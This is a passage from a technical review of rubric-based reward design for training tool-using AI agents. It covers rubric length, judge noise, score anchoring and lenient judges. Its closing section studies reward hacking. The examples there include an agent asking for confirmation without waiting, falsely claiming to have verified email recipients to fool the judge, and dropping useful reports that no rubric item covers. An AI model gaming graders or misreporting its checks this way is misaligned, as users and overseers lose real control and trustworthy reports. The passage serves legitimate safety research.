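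Several methods use parts of the compromise. Rezaei and colleagues showed that adding generated items to a human-written rubric can improve answers. The checklists by Viswanathan and colleagues share one universal item, but it isn't about safety. *RUBAS* (2026) grades every trajectory on the same four dimensions, three of which cover the safety of the agent's tool use, tool arguments and responses.

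But none of the studies discussed here has measured whether combining a fixed safety core with task-specific items makes tool use safer than either alone. It's also unknown whether the added items would weaken the core, for example by rewarding a more detailed summary that the agent can write only by opening the customer file. Testing this would require training separate agents with the core, the added items, and both together, then counting safety violations as well as completed tasks.

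## How many items does a rubric need?

There is no agreed number of items for a rubric. Published rubrics have anywhere from three to several dozen, partly because they cover different amounts of behaviour.

| Method | What one list covers | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| ARCO | One step | 3 |
| Wang and colleagues' list | One tool call | 10 |
| CM2 | One turn | Not stated |
| *Rubrics as Rewards* | One written answer | 7.5 on average |
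| DRACO, generated | Six attempts at one task | 6.3 on average |
| DRACO, fixed | Every task | 21 |
| Dumitru and colleagues' rubrics | One task | 47 in one example |

Models tend to write short lists when they can choose the length. Gunjal and colleagues asked for 7 to 20 items and got close to seven on average. Gandhi and colleagues let GPT-5.4 keep up to 24 criteria when it merged its proposals, but it kept about six. For CM2, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5 only for a "concise" checklist. Their template shows three items, though the van item's label suggests that its turn had at least four.

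### Experiments that varied the number

In the most direct test, Tian and colleagues trained ARCO with one, three, five, seven and nine criteria per step, using Qwen3-4B as the agent and HotpotQA as the dataset. They kept the recorded attempts for the first stage of training the same and changed only the criteria and their scores.

| Criteria per step | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.0 | 53.5 |
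| 3 | 42.8 | 55.1 |
| 5 | 41.4 | 54.3 |
| 7 | 40.6 | 53.6 |
| 9 | 42.4 | 55.2 |

Three criteria gave the most exact matches, but nine gave a slightly higher F1. The largest gap in exact matches is 2.2 points, or 11 questions out of 500, which is about the standard error of a single score. The test therefore suggests that going from three criteria to nine gains little, but it doesn't establish that three is the best number.

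The extra criteria mostly repeated the others. When Tian and colleagues grouped the criteria by meaning, nine criteria covered only about three themes. In one step, all seven criteria had exactly the same wording, but such copies were rare, and most duplicates made the same point in different words. Tian and colleagues interpret this repetition as a form of weighting, since a theme that appears in five of seven criteria determines five-sevenths of the step's score. This unplanned weighting may be useful.

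Gunjal and colleagues shortened their rubrics by removing whole categories of items. A model trained with all items scored 37.2% on HealthBench, and one trained with only the essential items scored 34.9%. Removing only the pitfalls made no difference. Their main medical dataset has about 2.4 essential items per question, so the essential-only rubrics were probably very short. But the experiment changed the kind of item as well as the number, so the lower score may come from missing content rather than from length.

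*RISE-RL* (2026) varied how many criteria it showed a model as guidance during writing. Showing five unmet criteria worked better than showing one, ten or all of them. These criteria were instructions to the writer, so the result is weak evidence of how many items a judge should score.

### When more items reduce noise

The statistical argument for a longer list is that a judge's mistakes average out. Suppose the judge gets each item wrong with probability $p$, its mistakes are independent, and the score is the plain average of $n$ items. The random error in the score then has variance

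$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

Mistakes about the same call are rarely independent, though. A judge that misreads who is on a mailing list may get every item about recipients wrong. If the mistakes on any two items have correlation $\rho$, the variance becomes

$$p(1-p)\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

The second term shrinks as the list grows, but the first doesn't. The table gives the standard deviation of the error for a judge that is wrong 10% of the time.

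| Items | Independent mistakes | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

With a correlation of 0.3, going from ten items to thirty achieves almost nothing.

Adding items to a rubric doesn't reduce a judge's consistent bias. DRACO's lenient judge, the agent's own model, passed about 30% of the items that GPT-5.4 had failed, but failed only 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 had passed. If GPT-5.4 was right, an attempt that met half its items would get about 0.65 from this judge on average, whether the rubric had five items or fifty.

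Zhang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, writing several checklists for the same turn in different words and averaging the results. This could reduce random errors and the effect of one badly worded item, but not a bias that the judge applies to every version.

### Items that add no signal

Items that every attempt passes can make a noisy score worse. Suppose a rubric has three items that separate the attempts in a group, so failing one lowers an attempt's score by 0.33. Adding seven items that every attempt meets reduces this difference to 0.10. With a perfect judge, the change wouldn't matter, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. But a real judge also makes mistakes on the seven new items. If it misjudges each item independently 10% of the time, the difference falls from 1.9 to 1.1 times the standard deviation of the score's error. This is a reason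 to remove such items before scoring, as DRACO does.

In *RuACT*, 61% of cases gave no training signal, because either every response met the item (35.7%) or none did (25.2%). With about 7.5 items per question, roughly three affect training at any one time.

DRACO's figures are similar. GPT-5.4 kept an average of 6.3 criteria when merging, and 46.5% of them, or about 2.9, were failed by at least one attempt. The agent's own model kept 15.3 from the same proposals, and 31.3% of those, or about 4.8, were failed by at least one attempt. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the extra criteria add length without signal, but their averages suggest a small gain. With nine more criteria, about two more could separate attempts, though some of these may overlap.

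Changing an item's weight can't make it useful if every attempt gets the same verdict on it. The item adds the same amount to every reward, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the mean. Splitting the item, as in *RuACT*, can help. The original item keeps half its weight, and up to three narrower items share the other half.

For Qwen3-4B, splitting alone raised the average score on four medical and scientific benchmarks from 56.5 to 57.3, no more than reweighting the items that still separate responses did. With a smaller model, splitting raised the average from 45.0 to 47.0, while reweighting raised it only to 45.3. In a separate test, splitting raised the reward's agreement with an independent judge of quality from 57.7% to 60.8%, while a shuffled control lowered it to 53.6%. The benefit therefore depends on what the new items check, not just on how many there are.

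### Overlapping items

If two items fail because of the same mistake, the agent loses credit for it twice. A checklist for the `send_email` call might require that the summary go only to the team, that nobody outside the company receive it, and that customers not receive internal documents. Emailing the summary to all customers fails all three. Here the overlap happens to add weight to a serious mistake, but three items about a missing subject line would do the same for a trivial one.

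Gandhi and colleagues tell GPT-5.4 to merge any criteria that would fail because of the same observable mistake, but overlap is hard to remove completely. On their own fixed list, an agent that invents a function name could fail both "Uses valid API calls" and "Checks docs when needed". A trainer can look for overlap by checking which items usually fail together, then merge those items or have them share one weight.

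### How a long list dilutes a serious failure

Suppose the checklist for `send_email` has ten equally weighted items. One agent sends an internal summary to every customer but does everything else correctly, so it fails only the safety item about recipients and scores 0.9. Another sends it to the team but forgets the subject line and the covering note, so it scores 0.8. GRPO would favour the first agent, even though its mistake is more serious.

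One remedy is to give the safety item more weight. If its weight is $s$ and the other nine items share the rest equally, the unsafe call scores $1-s$ and the safe call loses two-ninths of $1-s$. The safe call wins if

$$1-\frac{2(1-s)}{9}>1-s \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s>\frac{2}{11}$$

The safety item therefore needs more than 18% of the total weight, nearly twice its equal share. If the safe call misses a fraction $q$ of the other items, the safety item's share $s$ must satisfy $s>q/(1+q)$. If the safety item has more than half the weight, the safe call scores higher even if it misses every other item.

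*RUBAS*, which trains agents for safety, suggests that trainers can set such weights themselves. Agents trained with fixed weights for its dimensions were 0.1 to 3.0 points safer than agents trained with weights the judge chose for each task, with little change in usefulness. The comparison didn't test how much weight safety needs.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows dilution in medical answers. It trained Qwen3-4B with a weighted sum of many criteria as the reward. The model's score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-consensus criteria, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model had learned to collect easy points with long answers that buried or omitted the important decision. Changing the criteria's weights didn't solve the problem.

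Grouping the criteria helped more. The paper's method, ProRubric, sorts them into two to five groups, and a group earns credit only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the answer does something like delay urgent care. This raised the score on the case-specific criteria to 35.0 and on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, which is still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

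Grouping alone doesn't guarantee that a serious failure lowers the score more than minor ones do. Suppose the ten email items form groups of three, four and three, with the safety item in the first. The email to all customers loses the first group and scores 0.7. The safe email also scores 0.7 if its two minor failures are both in the last group, but only 0.3 if there is one in each of the last two groups.

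The same weakness appeared before training, when the paper's researchers tested the rewards by editing answers to 300 medical cases. Under the weighted sum, naming one more relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Grouping removed the gain from naming an item, but deleting the advice still lowered the reward by only 0.8 points, compared with 2.2 with the failure clauses.

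With a strict item, the email to all customers gets 0 and the safe one keeps its 0.8, however many minor items the list has. But one wrong verdict can then reduce a good score to 0. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of the strict items that a call meets, and its mistakes are independent, a good call gets 0 5% of the time with one strict item, 14% with three and 40% with ten. Strict items should therefore be few and easy to verify.

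When every attempt in a group fails a strict item, all the scores are zero, so GRPO also has no differences to learn from. Multiplying each score by, say, 0.3 instead of setting it to zero would preserve the differences between unsafe attempts and keep their scores at or below 0.3, so any safe attempt that scores more than 0.3 would still rank higher.

### Items that don't apply

Longer lists, especially general ones, are more likely to contain items that don't apply to a particular attempt. In DRACO, the judge answered "not applicable" in 10.7% of its verdicts on the fixed rubric and 1.9% on the generated ones. The item "Handles time correctly" didn't apply to about two-thirds of the attempts.

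Counting an item that doesn't apply as passed gives the agent credit for doing nothing, as Wang and colleagues' rule for empty tool responses does. Counting it as failed would encourage the agent to take irrelevant actions. DRACO leaves the item out of the score. With $p$ passes and $f$ fails, DRACO's score is $(p-f)/(p+f)$, which equals $2p/(p+f)-1$. Subtracting the fails therefore doesn't penalize them more heavily. The score ranks attempts in the same order as the share of applicable items passed, and GRPO removes the difference in scale.

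Leaving out items that don't apply can still reward the wrong behaviour. Consider the item "If the agent opens the customer file, it copies no personal data into the summary." If an agent never opens the file, this item is left out. Suppose the agent passes four other items and fails one, so it scores $(4-1)/5=0.60$. An agent that does the same work but opens the file needlessly, without copying anything, gets one extra pass and scores $(5-1)/6=0.67$.

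The item should instead require that the summary contain no personal data, which applies in both cases. CM2 prevents this problem by instructing GPT-5 not to use "if" or "when" in its questions. DRACO allows conditional items, but tells its judge to choose "fail" over "not applicable" when in doubt.

### The cost of judging

How much computation an extra item adds depends on how the judge receives the list. CM2's judging prompt contains only one item, so ten items over the four steps of the feedback task could require 40 judge calls per attempt, or 1,920 for a group of 48 attempts. DRACO's judge scores the whole list in one call per attempt, so more items mainly make that call longer.

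A judge may become less accurate when one prompt contains many items, since it has to find evidence for all of them at once. None of these experiments measured accuracy against the length of the list, but the indirect evidence doesn't show a problem. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40% of the loss on the physicians' criteria, slightly more than grouping the original criteria did. Gunjal and colleagues also got their best results from a single overall rating. But both experiments changed two things together: how many items the judge considered at a time and how the verdicts combine into a score.

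### A sensible number

For a single call, about three distinct criteria are a reasonable starting point. ARCO's results with one to nine criteria were too close to identify a best number, but the extra criteria mostly repeated the same three themes. ARCO's agents could only search or answer, so they could do little harm. A call such as `send_email` also needs a strict criterion for each serious harm it could cause, for a total of about five. A simple database query may need only two or three.

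For a whole task, six to eight items match what strong models write when they choose the length. Only about three of these may separate attempts at any one time, but which three can change as the agent improves. For the feedback task, the list could cover:

- the date range of the query
- whether the agent fetched all the comments
- the most frequent complaint
- the number of comments behind it
- personal data in the summary (strict)
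- the recipients of the email (strict)
- files opened without need
- whether the closing reply is truthful

A longer task with more separate requirements would justify more items, as in Dumitru and colleagues' 47-item rubric. The support for using six to eight items comes mainly from common practice, because none of these experiments trained agents on whole tasks while varying only the length of the list.

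## How are the judge's scores anchored?

A rubric helps only if the judge applies it to every attempt in the same way. Suppose four attempts at the feedback task are equally good, but the judge scores two of them 0.79 and the other two 0.81. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the first two get an advantage of −1 and the others +1, the same as if the scores had been 0 and 1.

Random differences like this mostly cancel out over many groups. But if a judge always scores longer emails slightly higher, even by only 0.02 points, every such group pushes the agent towards longer emails.

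An equal shift in every score in a group does no harm, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Drift in the judge's scores during training therefore matters mainly if the method uses a fixed threshold, or if the trainer uses the average score to track the agent's progress.

One response is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, as CM2 does. The advantages in the example would then be only ±0.01. *AWPO* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes Dr.GRPO, an algorithm without the division, among its baselines for training tool use. Dr.GRPO scored 7.0 points higher than ordinary GRPO on the multi-turn part of BFCL with a four-billion-parameter model, but 4.0 points lower on API-Bank, another tool-use benchmark, with an eight-billion-parameter model. A program scored the attempts in both cases, so these results don't show how much the change helps with a noisy judge.

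The other response is to anchor the scores, which means tying each one to a fixed meaning. (*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) uses "anchors" differently, for the rubrics themselves.)

### Yes-or-no items

When a judge grades with five equally weighted yes-or-no items, any two attempts get either the same score or scores at least 0.2 apart, so it can't give one 0.79 and the other 0.81. This fits Zhang and colleagues' view that such items make judging more stable.

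A yes-or-no checklist replaces many small scoring errors with fewer large ones. Suppose four attempts are perfect, but the judge wrongly answers "no" to one of five equally weighted questions for one attempt. The scores are then 1, 1, 1 and 0.8, which GRPO turns into advantages of +0.58 for the first three attempts and −1.73 for the fourth. If the judge gets each answer wrong 10% of the time, independently, four equally good attempts get unequal scores in 87% of groups. At an error rate of 2%, this happens in 33% of groups.

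Yes-or-no items help only if the judge rarely gets them wrong, and that depends on how they are worded. "The summary is accurate" leaves the judge to decide whether "about 200 comments" is an error when there were 212. A pass condition can settle this by allowing rounding to the nearest hundred. A failure example can settle another borderline case by showing that a summary with the right number for the wrong month fails.

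Yes-or-no verdicts also discard information. Bansal et al. and Gunjal et al. both had some success with graded scores, but none of the studies discussed here has compared yes-or-no and graded verdicts on the same criteria for tool calls.

### Levels with fixed descriptions

A graded scale can have anchors too, if each level has a description. In *AWPO*, the judge is Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model. It reads the agent's reasoning for a tool call and compares it with reference reasoning written by other models and with the correct calls. Its instructions define six levels:

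| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | Perfect match with the reference |
| 0.90 | Excellent logic, minor difference in style |
| 0.75 | Good path, minor flaws in arguments |
| 0.50 | Fair, but misses details or steps |
| 0.25 | Poor, with significant tool errors |
| 0.00 | Complete failure or irrelevant |

The instructions also set penalties for certain mistakes. Leaving out a required tool lowers the score to 0.50 or 0.25, and inventing a tool lowers it to 0.25 or 0. A wrong argument must also lower the score, but the judge decides by how much. If the agent emails the summary to `all-customers` instead of the team, the judge could call this a minor flaw in an argument (0.75) or a significant tool error (0.25), because the scores are described only in general terms.

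If the judge must pick from fixed levels, two equally good attempts near the border between two levels can get 0.75 and 0.90, whereas a judge that could pick any number might give them 0.79 and 0.81. Lin and colleagues expect fixed levels to make the judge's scores less variable, but they didn't test this against letting it pick any number.

They did test a second safeguard, which limits the judge's influence on training. A program first checks the format of the call and compares its tools and arguments with the correct ones. Lin and colleagues then calculate one advantage from the program's score, $A^{\text{out}}$, and another from the sum of the program's and the judge's scores, $A^{\text{mix}}$. Apart from a factor for the difficulty of the task, the final advantage is

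$$A = (1-w)\,A^{\text{out}} + w\,A^{\text{mix}}, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma^{\text{mix}}}{\sigma^{\text{out}}+\sigma^{\text{mix}}}$$

where $\sigma^{\text{out}}$ and $\sigma^{\text{mix}}$ are the standard deviations of the two scores within the group. If they are 0.2 and 0.3, then $w$ is 0.6. If $w$ reaches a preset cap, the method sets it to zero and ignores the judge for that group. It also ignores the judge if every attempt already has the program's full score.

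If the program gives every attempt in a group the same score, $\sigma^{\text{out}}$ is zero and $w$ is almost 1, so any cap noticeably below 1 excludes the judge's scores. This prevents a difference of 0.02 in those scores from deciding the advantages. But it also excludes the judge from groups where the program can't distinguish between attempts, which is where Lin and colleagues wanted to use it.

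The safeguard seems to work overall. Training on the sum of the two scores alone lowered accuracy on the multi-turn part of BFCL from 52.1% to 48.1% with the four-billion-parameter model, from 40.5% to 38.1% with a larger model, and from 18.6% to 15.5% with a smaller one.

SCRIBE, the method with a library of skills, ties its scores of 0 to 3 to named mistakes. One skill is handling requests the agent can't fulfil because it lacks data or access. For that skill, inventing a tool's output scores 0, reporting the limitation without suggesting a next step scores 1, and refusing when a workable alternative exists scores 2. This leaves the judge less room for interpretation than labels like "poor" or "fair" would, at least for mistakes on the list.

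Jiang and Ferraro then adjust the scores using task outcomes. For each type of subgoal, they calculate how often the agent completes the whole task after scoring 0, 1, 2 or 3. If tasks succeed about as often after a 2 as after a 3, they raise the 2. This ties the scores to success rates, but it can erase penalties for mistakes that don't affect the outcome. An agent that needlessly opens `customers.csv` completes the feedback task just as often as one that doesn't, so the adjustment could remove the only penalty it received.

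### Treating close scores as ties

A trainer can ignore score differences that are too small to trust, without changing how the judge scores. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, tested this on reward models, which give each response a continuous score without written criteria. They argue that many requests have several equally good answers and that a reward model should score these equally.

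One example asks for the name of a winner at Wimbledon 2019. Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, are both correct answers. Skywork V1, a leading reward model, gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3. It gave Jack Sock, who didn't win, −18.8, slightly higher than Farah's score.

The paper measures two properties of a reward model $r$. Discriminative ability is the probability that a better response $a$ outscores a worse response $b$ by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses score within $\epsilon$ of each other:

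$$D(\epsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b)+\epsilon \mid a \text{ better than } b\big)$$

$$\mathrm{Spec}(\epsilon) = P\big(|r(a)-r(b)| \le \epsilon \mid a, b \text{ equally good}\big)$$

A reward model can have perfect discriminative ability but very poor specificity. Suppose quality levels are one point apart, and uniform noise shifts each score by less than half a point in either direction. A better response then always outscores a worse one, but two equally good responses almost never get the same score. Treating scores less than $\epsilon$ apart as tied raises specificity to $\epsilon(2-\epsilon)$ but lowers discriminative ability between neighbouring levels to $1-\epsilon^2/2$. The average of the two measures peaks at 5/6, when $\epsilon = 2/3$.

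With two levels of quality, a cut-off halfway between them makes both measures perfect. But a cut-off through the middle of a level would give different scores to half of all pairs of equally good responses from that level. A yes-or-no item has the same problem when many attempts are close to its pass condition.

Trainers don't know where the levels are, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate which scores are too close to separate. They run the reward model four times on each response, randomly switching off 2% of its internal units each time, and measure how much the score varies. If responses $i$ and $j$ have estimated scores $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ and standard deviations $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$, the probability that their scores differ by less than $\Delta$ is

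$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta-(\mu_i-\mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{-\Delta-(\mu_i-\mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An algorithm groups responses so that this probability exceeds a set level for every pair in a cluster. Each response's new reward is the rank of its cluster.

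The test covered four reward models and used the part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark in which prompts can have several correct answers. Each cell gives the percentage before and after clustering.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Prompts with every correct answer above every wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 99.0 → 74.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 88.2 → 67.7 |
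| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 83.3 → 35.3 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 68.6 → 36.3 |

The average of the first two measures rose for all four models. The drawback, shown in the last column, is that clustering often puts a wrong answer in the same cluster as a correct one. Simply splitting the scores at the median did worse than leaving them unchanged.

Training is the more important test. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using GRPO with each reward model, at two strengths of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, with three runs per setting. Testing on three benchmarks gave 24 comparisons. Clustered rewards beat the original rewards by more than one standard deviation in ten of them, and the other 14 showed no clear difference. A gap of one standard deviation is weak evidence with three runs, but if clustering had no effect, some of the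 clear differences should have favoured the original rewards.

Part of the benefit was that clustering limited the damage from a poor reward model. With GRM and the weaker penalty, accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 47.2% before training to 39.5% with the original rewards, but only to 45.9% with clustered ones. In two other settings, however, models trained with clustered rewards answered the examples in the MATH prompt instead of the actual question, a failure that also occurred with the original rewards. One setting was ArmoRM with the weaker penalty. The other was Skywork V2 with the stronger penalty, where one failed run out of three lowered the average to 33.4%, compared with 51.6% for the original rewards. This result counts as "no clear difference" only because the clustered runs varied so much.

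Another experiment used a reward model with a known bias. In training, 80% of its pairs rewarded following instructions and 20% rewarded cautious words such as "possibly". A model trained on the original scores filled its answers with such words and followed instructions less well. A model trained on clustered scores hedged less and kept its accuracy. In the RewardBench test, averaging four scores per response was no better than using one, which makes sense because averaging can't remove a consistent bias.

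Gandhi and colleagues cite this work as a reason for limiting DRACO's verdicts to "pass", "fail" and "not applicable". But Viswanathan and colleagues tested only reward models on written answers, not judges with rubrics. A trainer could apply the idea to a rubric by scoring each attempt several times and treating two attempts as tied if their scores differ by no more than the variation between repeated scores of the same attempt. This would multiply the number of calls to the judge, and none of these studies tests it on tool calls.

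### Letting a program settle the facts

Checking a criterion with code keeps the judge's score on it from drifting. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) trains a small judge that can write and run Python code. The system, ReVeR, writes a rubric of hard rules and graded principles from the instruction alone. The judge decides which criteria need code, such as a word limit or a banned term, and assesses the others by reading. It learned from a stronger model's judgments, 58.9% of which involved running code.

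Each hard rule scores 0 or 1, and missing evidence counts as 0. Each principle scores between 0 and 100. If a response meets $h$ hard rules and its average score on the principles is $\bar p$, the total is

$$S = h + \frac{\bar p}{101}$$

The second part is always less than 1, so a response that meets one more hard rule always wins, however poor its style.

This order doesn't protect against small differences in the judge's scores between responses that meet the same number of hard rules. Suppose two feedback summaries both stay under the word limit and name no customers, and the judge gives them 60 and 62 for clarity. Their totals are 2.594 and 2.614. The formula doesn't define what a score of 60 means, but in a group of two, GRPO would turn this difference into advantages of −1 and +1.

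ReVeR predicted preferences more accurately on average than larger models that compare responses in pairs. That result reflects the whole method, not just its use of code, and it comes from chat and instruction-following tasks. Many facts about tool calls are even easier to check, because arguments have names and exact values. A program can confirm that `to` is "team", but it would need access to the mailing list to confirm who receives the email, and a Python interpreter alone doesn't provide that.

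*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for questions about images that divides the work differently. For criteria with an exact answer, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response and a program compares it with the right one. The language model never sees the right value. If it knew, in the feedback task, that there were 212 comments, it might report "212" even if the summary gave 221. For other criteria, the judge compares the response with a written reference and gives 0, 0.5 or 1.

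Yu and colleagues then stretch small gaps between scores, the opposite of clustering. Some of their programs measure how closely a text matches the correct one, and responses with one mistake or ten can both score above 0.9. If every response in a group passes the threshold on such a criterion, the method maps the lowest score to 0.5 and the highest to 1, so scores of 0.91 and 0.99 become 0.5 and 1.

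With a single criterion, stretching the scores would make no difference, because GRPO rescales them anyway. With several criteria, it gives the stretched criterion more influence on the total. That makes sense when a program measures the criterion and the gap reflects a real difference, but stretching a judge's scores of 0.79 and 0.81 would amplify noise. The method also sets the reward to zero if a response falls short of full marks on two essential criteria after stretching, so two small gaps can remove the entire reward.

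### Re-scoring fixed examples

A trainer can check whether a judge's standards change by having it score the same examples again. Jiang and Ferraro chose 20 mathematics subgoals and 20 tool-use subgoals, and had the judge score each one five times at different points in training. The scores stayed the same for all the mathematics subgoals and for 18 of the 20 tool-use subgoals.

Rescoring a fixed set of examples takes little compute and can catch changes in scoring caused by an updated judge model or, in SCRIBE, by the regular revision of the skill library. However, the examples stay the same while the agent changes, so a judge can score them consistently and still be unreliable on a kind of attempt that appears only late in training.

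Another way to anchor scores is to give the judge a reference attempt to compare against. Lin and colleagues tell their judge to treat the correct sequence of tool calls as the absolute standard. This makes scoring more uniform, but it can penalise equally good alternative sequences, which CM2's rules allow.

### How a lenient judge affects training

The lenient judge in DRACO, the agent's own model Qwen3.6-27B, shows how a judge's errors can develop during training. It agreed with GPT-5.4 on 89.4% of 60,689 verdicts, but even a judge that passed everything would have agreed on 72.0%.

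Over the whole run, Qwen passed 30.4% of the items that GPT-5.4 had failed. This share rose from 22.1% in the first quarter of training to 34.9% in the last, while overall agreement fell by less than two points. Overall agreement can therefore stay nearly steady while a judge misses a growing share of mistakes, especially as mistakes become rarer.

Gandhi and colleagues regard leniency as the safer error because it narrows the score differences within a group of attempts instead of changing their order. This is mostly true. Suppose one attempt fails two items and another fails one, and the judge overlooks each failure 30.4% of the time, independently. The judge ranks the attempts correctly in 61% of cases, scores them equally in 32% and reverses them in 6%. But if the judge overlooks a failure on the item about the email's recipients, the agent gets full credit for a serious violation.

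For training, Gandhi and colleagues made the agent's model a stricter judge by having it score each attempt three times and passing an item only if all three verdicts were "pass". They also let it reason at length before judging. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by agents trained with each judge.

| Judge during training | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, harder | τ-bench, banking |
|---|---|---|---|
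| Agent's own model, one quick verdict | 79.3 | 54.3 | 18.6 |
| Agent's own model, three verdicts with reasoning | 81.1 | 61.0 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3 | 61.5 | 20.4 |

The stricter version did better on all three tests, and judging cost $316 over 100 training steps, compared with $1,607 for GPT-5.4. But it introduced reasoning and the unanimity rule together, so the gain may come from the reasoning and not the rule. Gandhi and colleagues measured leniency only for the quick version.

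Requiring all three verdicts to be passes helps less if the judge repeats its mistakes. If the verdicts were independent, the rule would reduce the share of overlooked failures from 30.4% to 2.8%, but raise the share of successes wrongly marked as failures from 1.3% to 3.8%. If the judge overlooks the same failures every time, the rule won't reduce the share it overlooks. Three verdicts from the same model on the same attempt are probably far from independent.

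### Consistent but wrong

A judge that treats `all-customers` as an internal mailing list will approve the misdirected email every time, so its scores will be perfectly consistent but wrong. A second judge that makes the same mistake will agree with it. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own evaluation. They compared Qwen with GPT-5.4 rather than with people, so their figures measure agreement between models, not correctness.

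Checks against human judgment are rarer and often small. Jiang and Ferraro inspected 100 of their judge's scores and found no systematic disagreement, but they gave no agreement rate. Xie and colleagues found 89% agreement on verdicts in mathematics, while Fan and colleagues, in a larger test of tool-using agents, found at most 72% for the leading models. Agreement may be lower there because judging whether a step was helpful, neutral or wrong is harder than checking one item, but the tasks also differed.

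Even a strong model with a rubric and a code interpreter often disagrees with preference labels. When Liu and Wang prepared training data for ReVeR, the model scored the preferred response higher in 73% of pairs. It reversed the preference in about 20%, scored the two responses equally in about 5% and produced invalid output in the rest. Liu and Wang trained their judge only on the pairs where the model's scores matched the label. Discarding the other pairs may have removed some wrong labels, but it also removed many of the cases where a judge most needs correction.

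The right measure of correctness isn't obvious either. When Liu and Wang used reinforcement learning to make ReVeR's rubrics better at predicting preferences, the rubrics became less similar to those written by experts. GRPO training with the most accurate pairwise rubric model they tested made the trained model worse at following instructions.

For tool calls, a more direct check would be to have people label a fixed set of calls that includes many violations. In a random sample of 100 calls, a violation that occurs 1% of the time would appear about once, which is almost no evidence of whether the judge detects it. With 20 known violations, a judge with a 30% miss rate would miss about six, and one with a 5% miss rate would miss about one. Re-scoring the same set during training would test both the judge's consistency and its accuracy.

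## How can an agent score well and still act badly?

Labelled tool calls can show how accurately a judge grades an agent's current attempts. But training changes those attempts to raise the score, so if the judge accepts certain bad calls, the agent will tend to make more of them. The score then rises while the behaviour it should measure stays the same or gets worse, which is called reward hacking.

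Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the true quality, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases and $\varepsilon$ is random error. Training can increase $B$ because a bias favours the same behaviour every time. Reward hacking occurs when the average of $B$ rises and the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ doesn't.

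An agent can get undeserved credit by satisfying an item's wording but not its purpose. Suppose an item requires the agent to ask for confirmation before sending an email. The agent might learn to write "Shall I go ahead?" before every call, including harmless database queries, and then make the call without waiting for an answer. The agent passes the item, but the user has no more control than before.

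An agent can also persuade the judge with a false claim. Before calling `send_email(to="list-07")`, it might claim to have checked that everyone on the list belongs to the team, although it never looked up the list. A judge that trusts this claim will pass the agent on the rubric item about recipients.

Finally, an agent can stop doing something useful that no rubric item mentions. Before training, it might have told the user when some comments were missing from the database. If the rubric doesn't cover this, stopping doesn't lower the agent's score, even with a perfectly accurate judge, and it leaves more room for steps that earn credit.

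An agent can score well and still act badly without intending to cheat, because GRPO reinforces whatever the higher-scoring attempts have in common. But OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that, at some points in training, several leading models reasoned explicitly, without special prompting, about what the grader would reward.

### Skipping the reasoning

*RUBAS* trains agents for safety. Its researchers were concerned that an agent could leave out its reasoning entirely and still satisfy the safety items, so they subtract 0.6 from the reward if the reasoning before the final reply is empty. Rubric scores range from −1 to 1, so this penalty equals the loss from failing 30% of the rubric by weight.

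The penalty applies only to empty reasoning, so a single meaningless sentence would avoid it. It also has no effect once every attempt in a group has empty reasoning, so it has to work before the agent always leaves its reasoning empty. The paper's ablations test the rubric's dimensions and their weights but not this penalty, so its benefit is unknown.

Most measurements of reward hacking with rubrics come from written answers rather than tool calls.

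### When the score and quality separate

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. Every 25 updates, three leading models from different companies graded the same answers with the same rubrics. The researchers took the rubric items that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous check and measured the share, by weight, that all three models rejected.

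| Subject | Weak judge, first check → end of training | Strong judge, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% → 75% | 19–28% |

With the weak judge, most new credit was eventually undeserved. The undeserved share may have risen partly because real improvements became rarer. But the model's HealthBench score also fell after peaking at 0.293 at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its earlier gain. With the strong judge, the score kept rising and reached 0.316.

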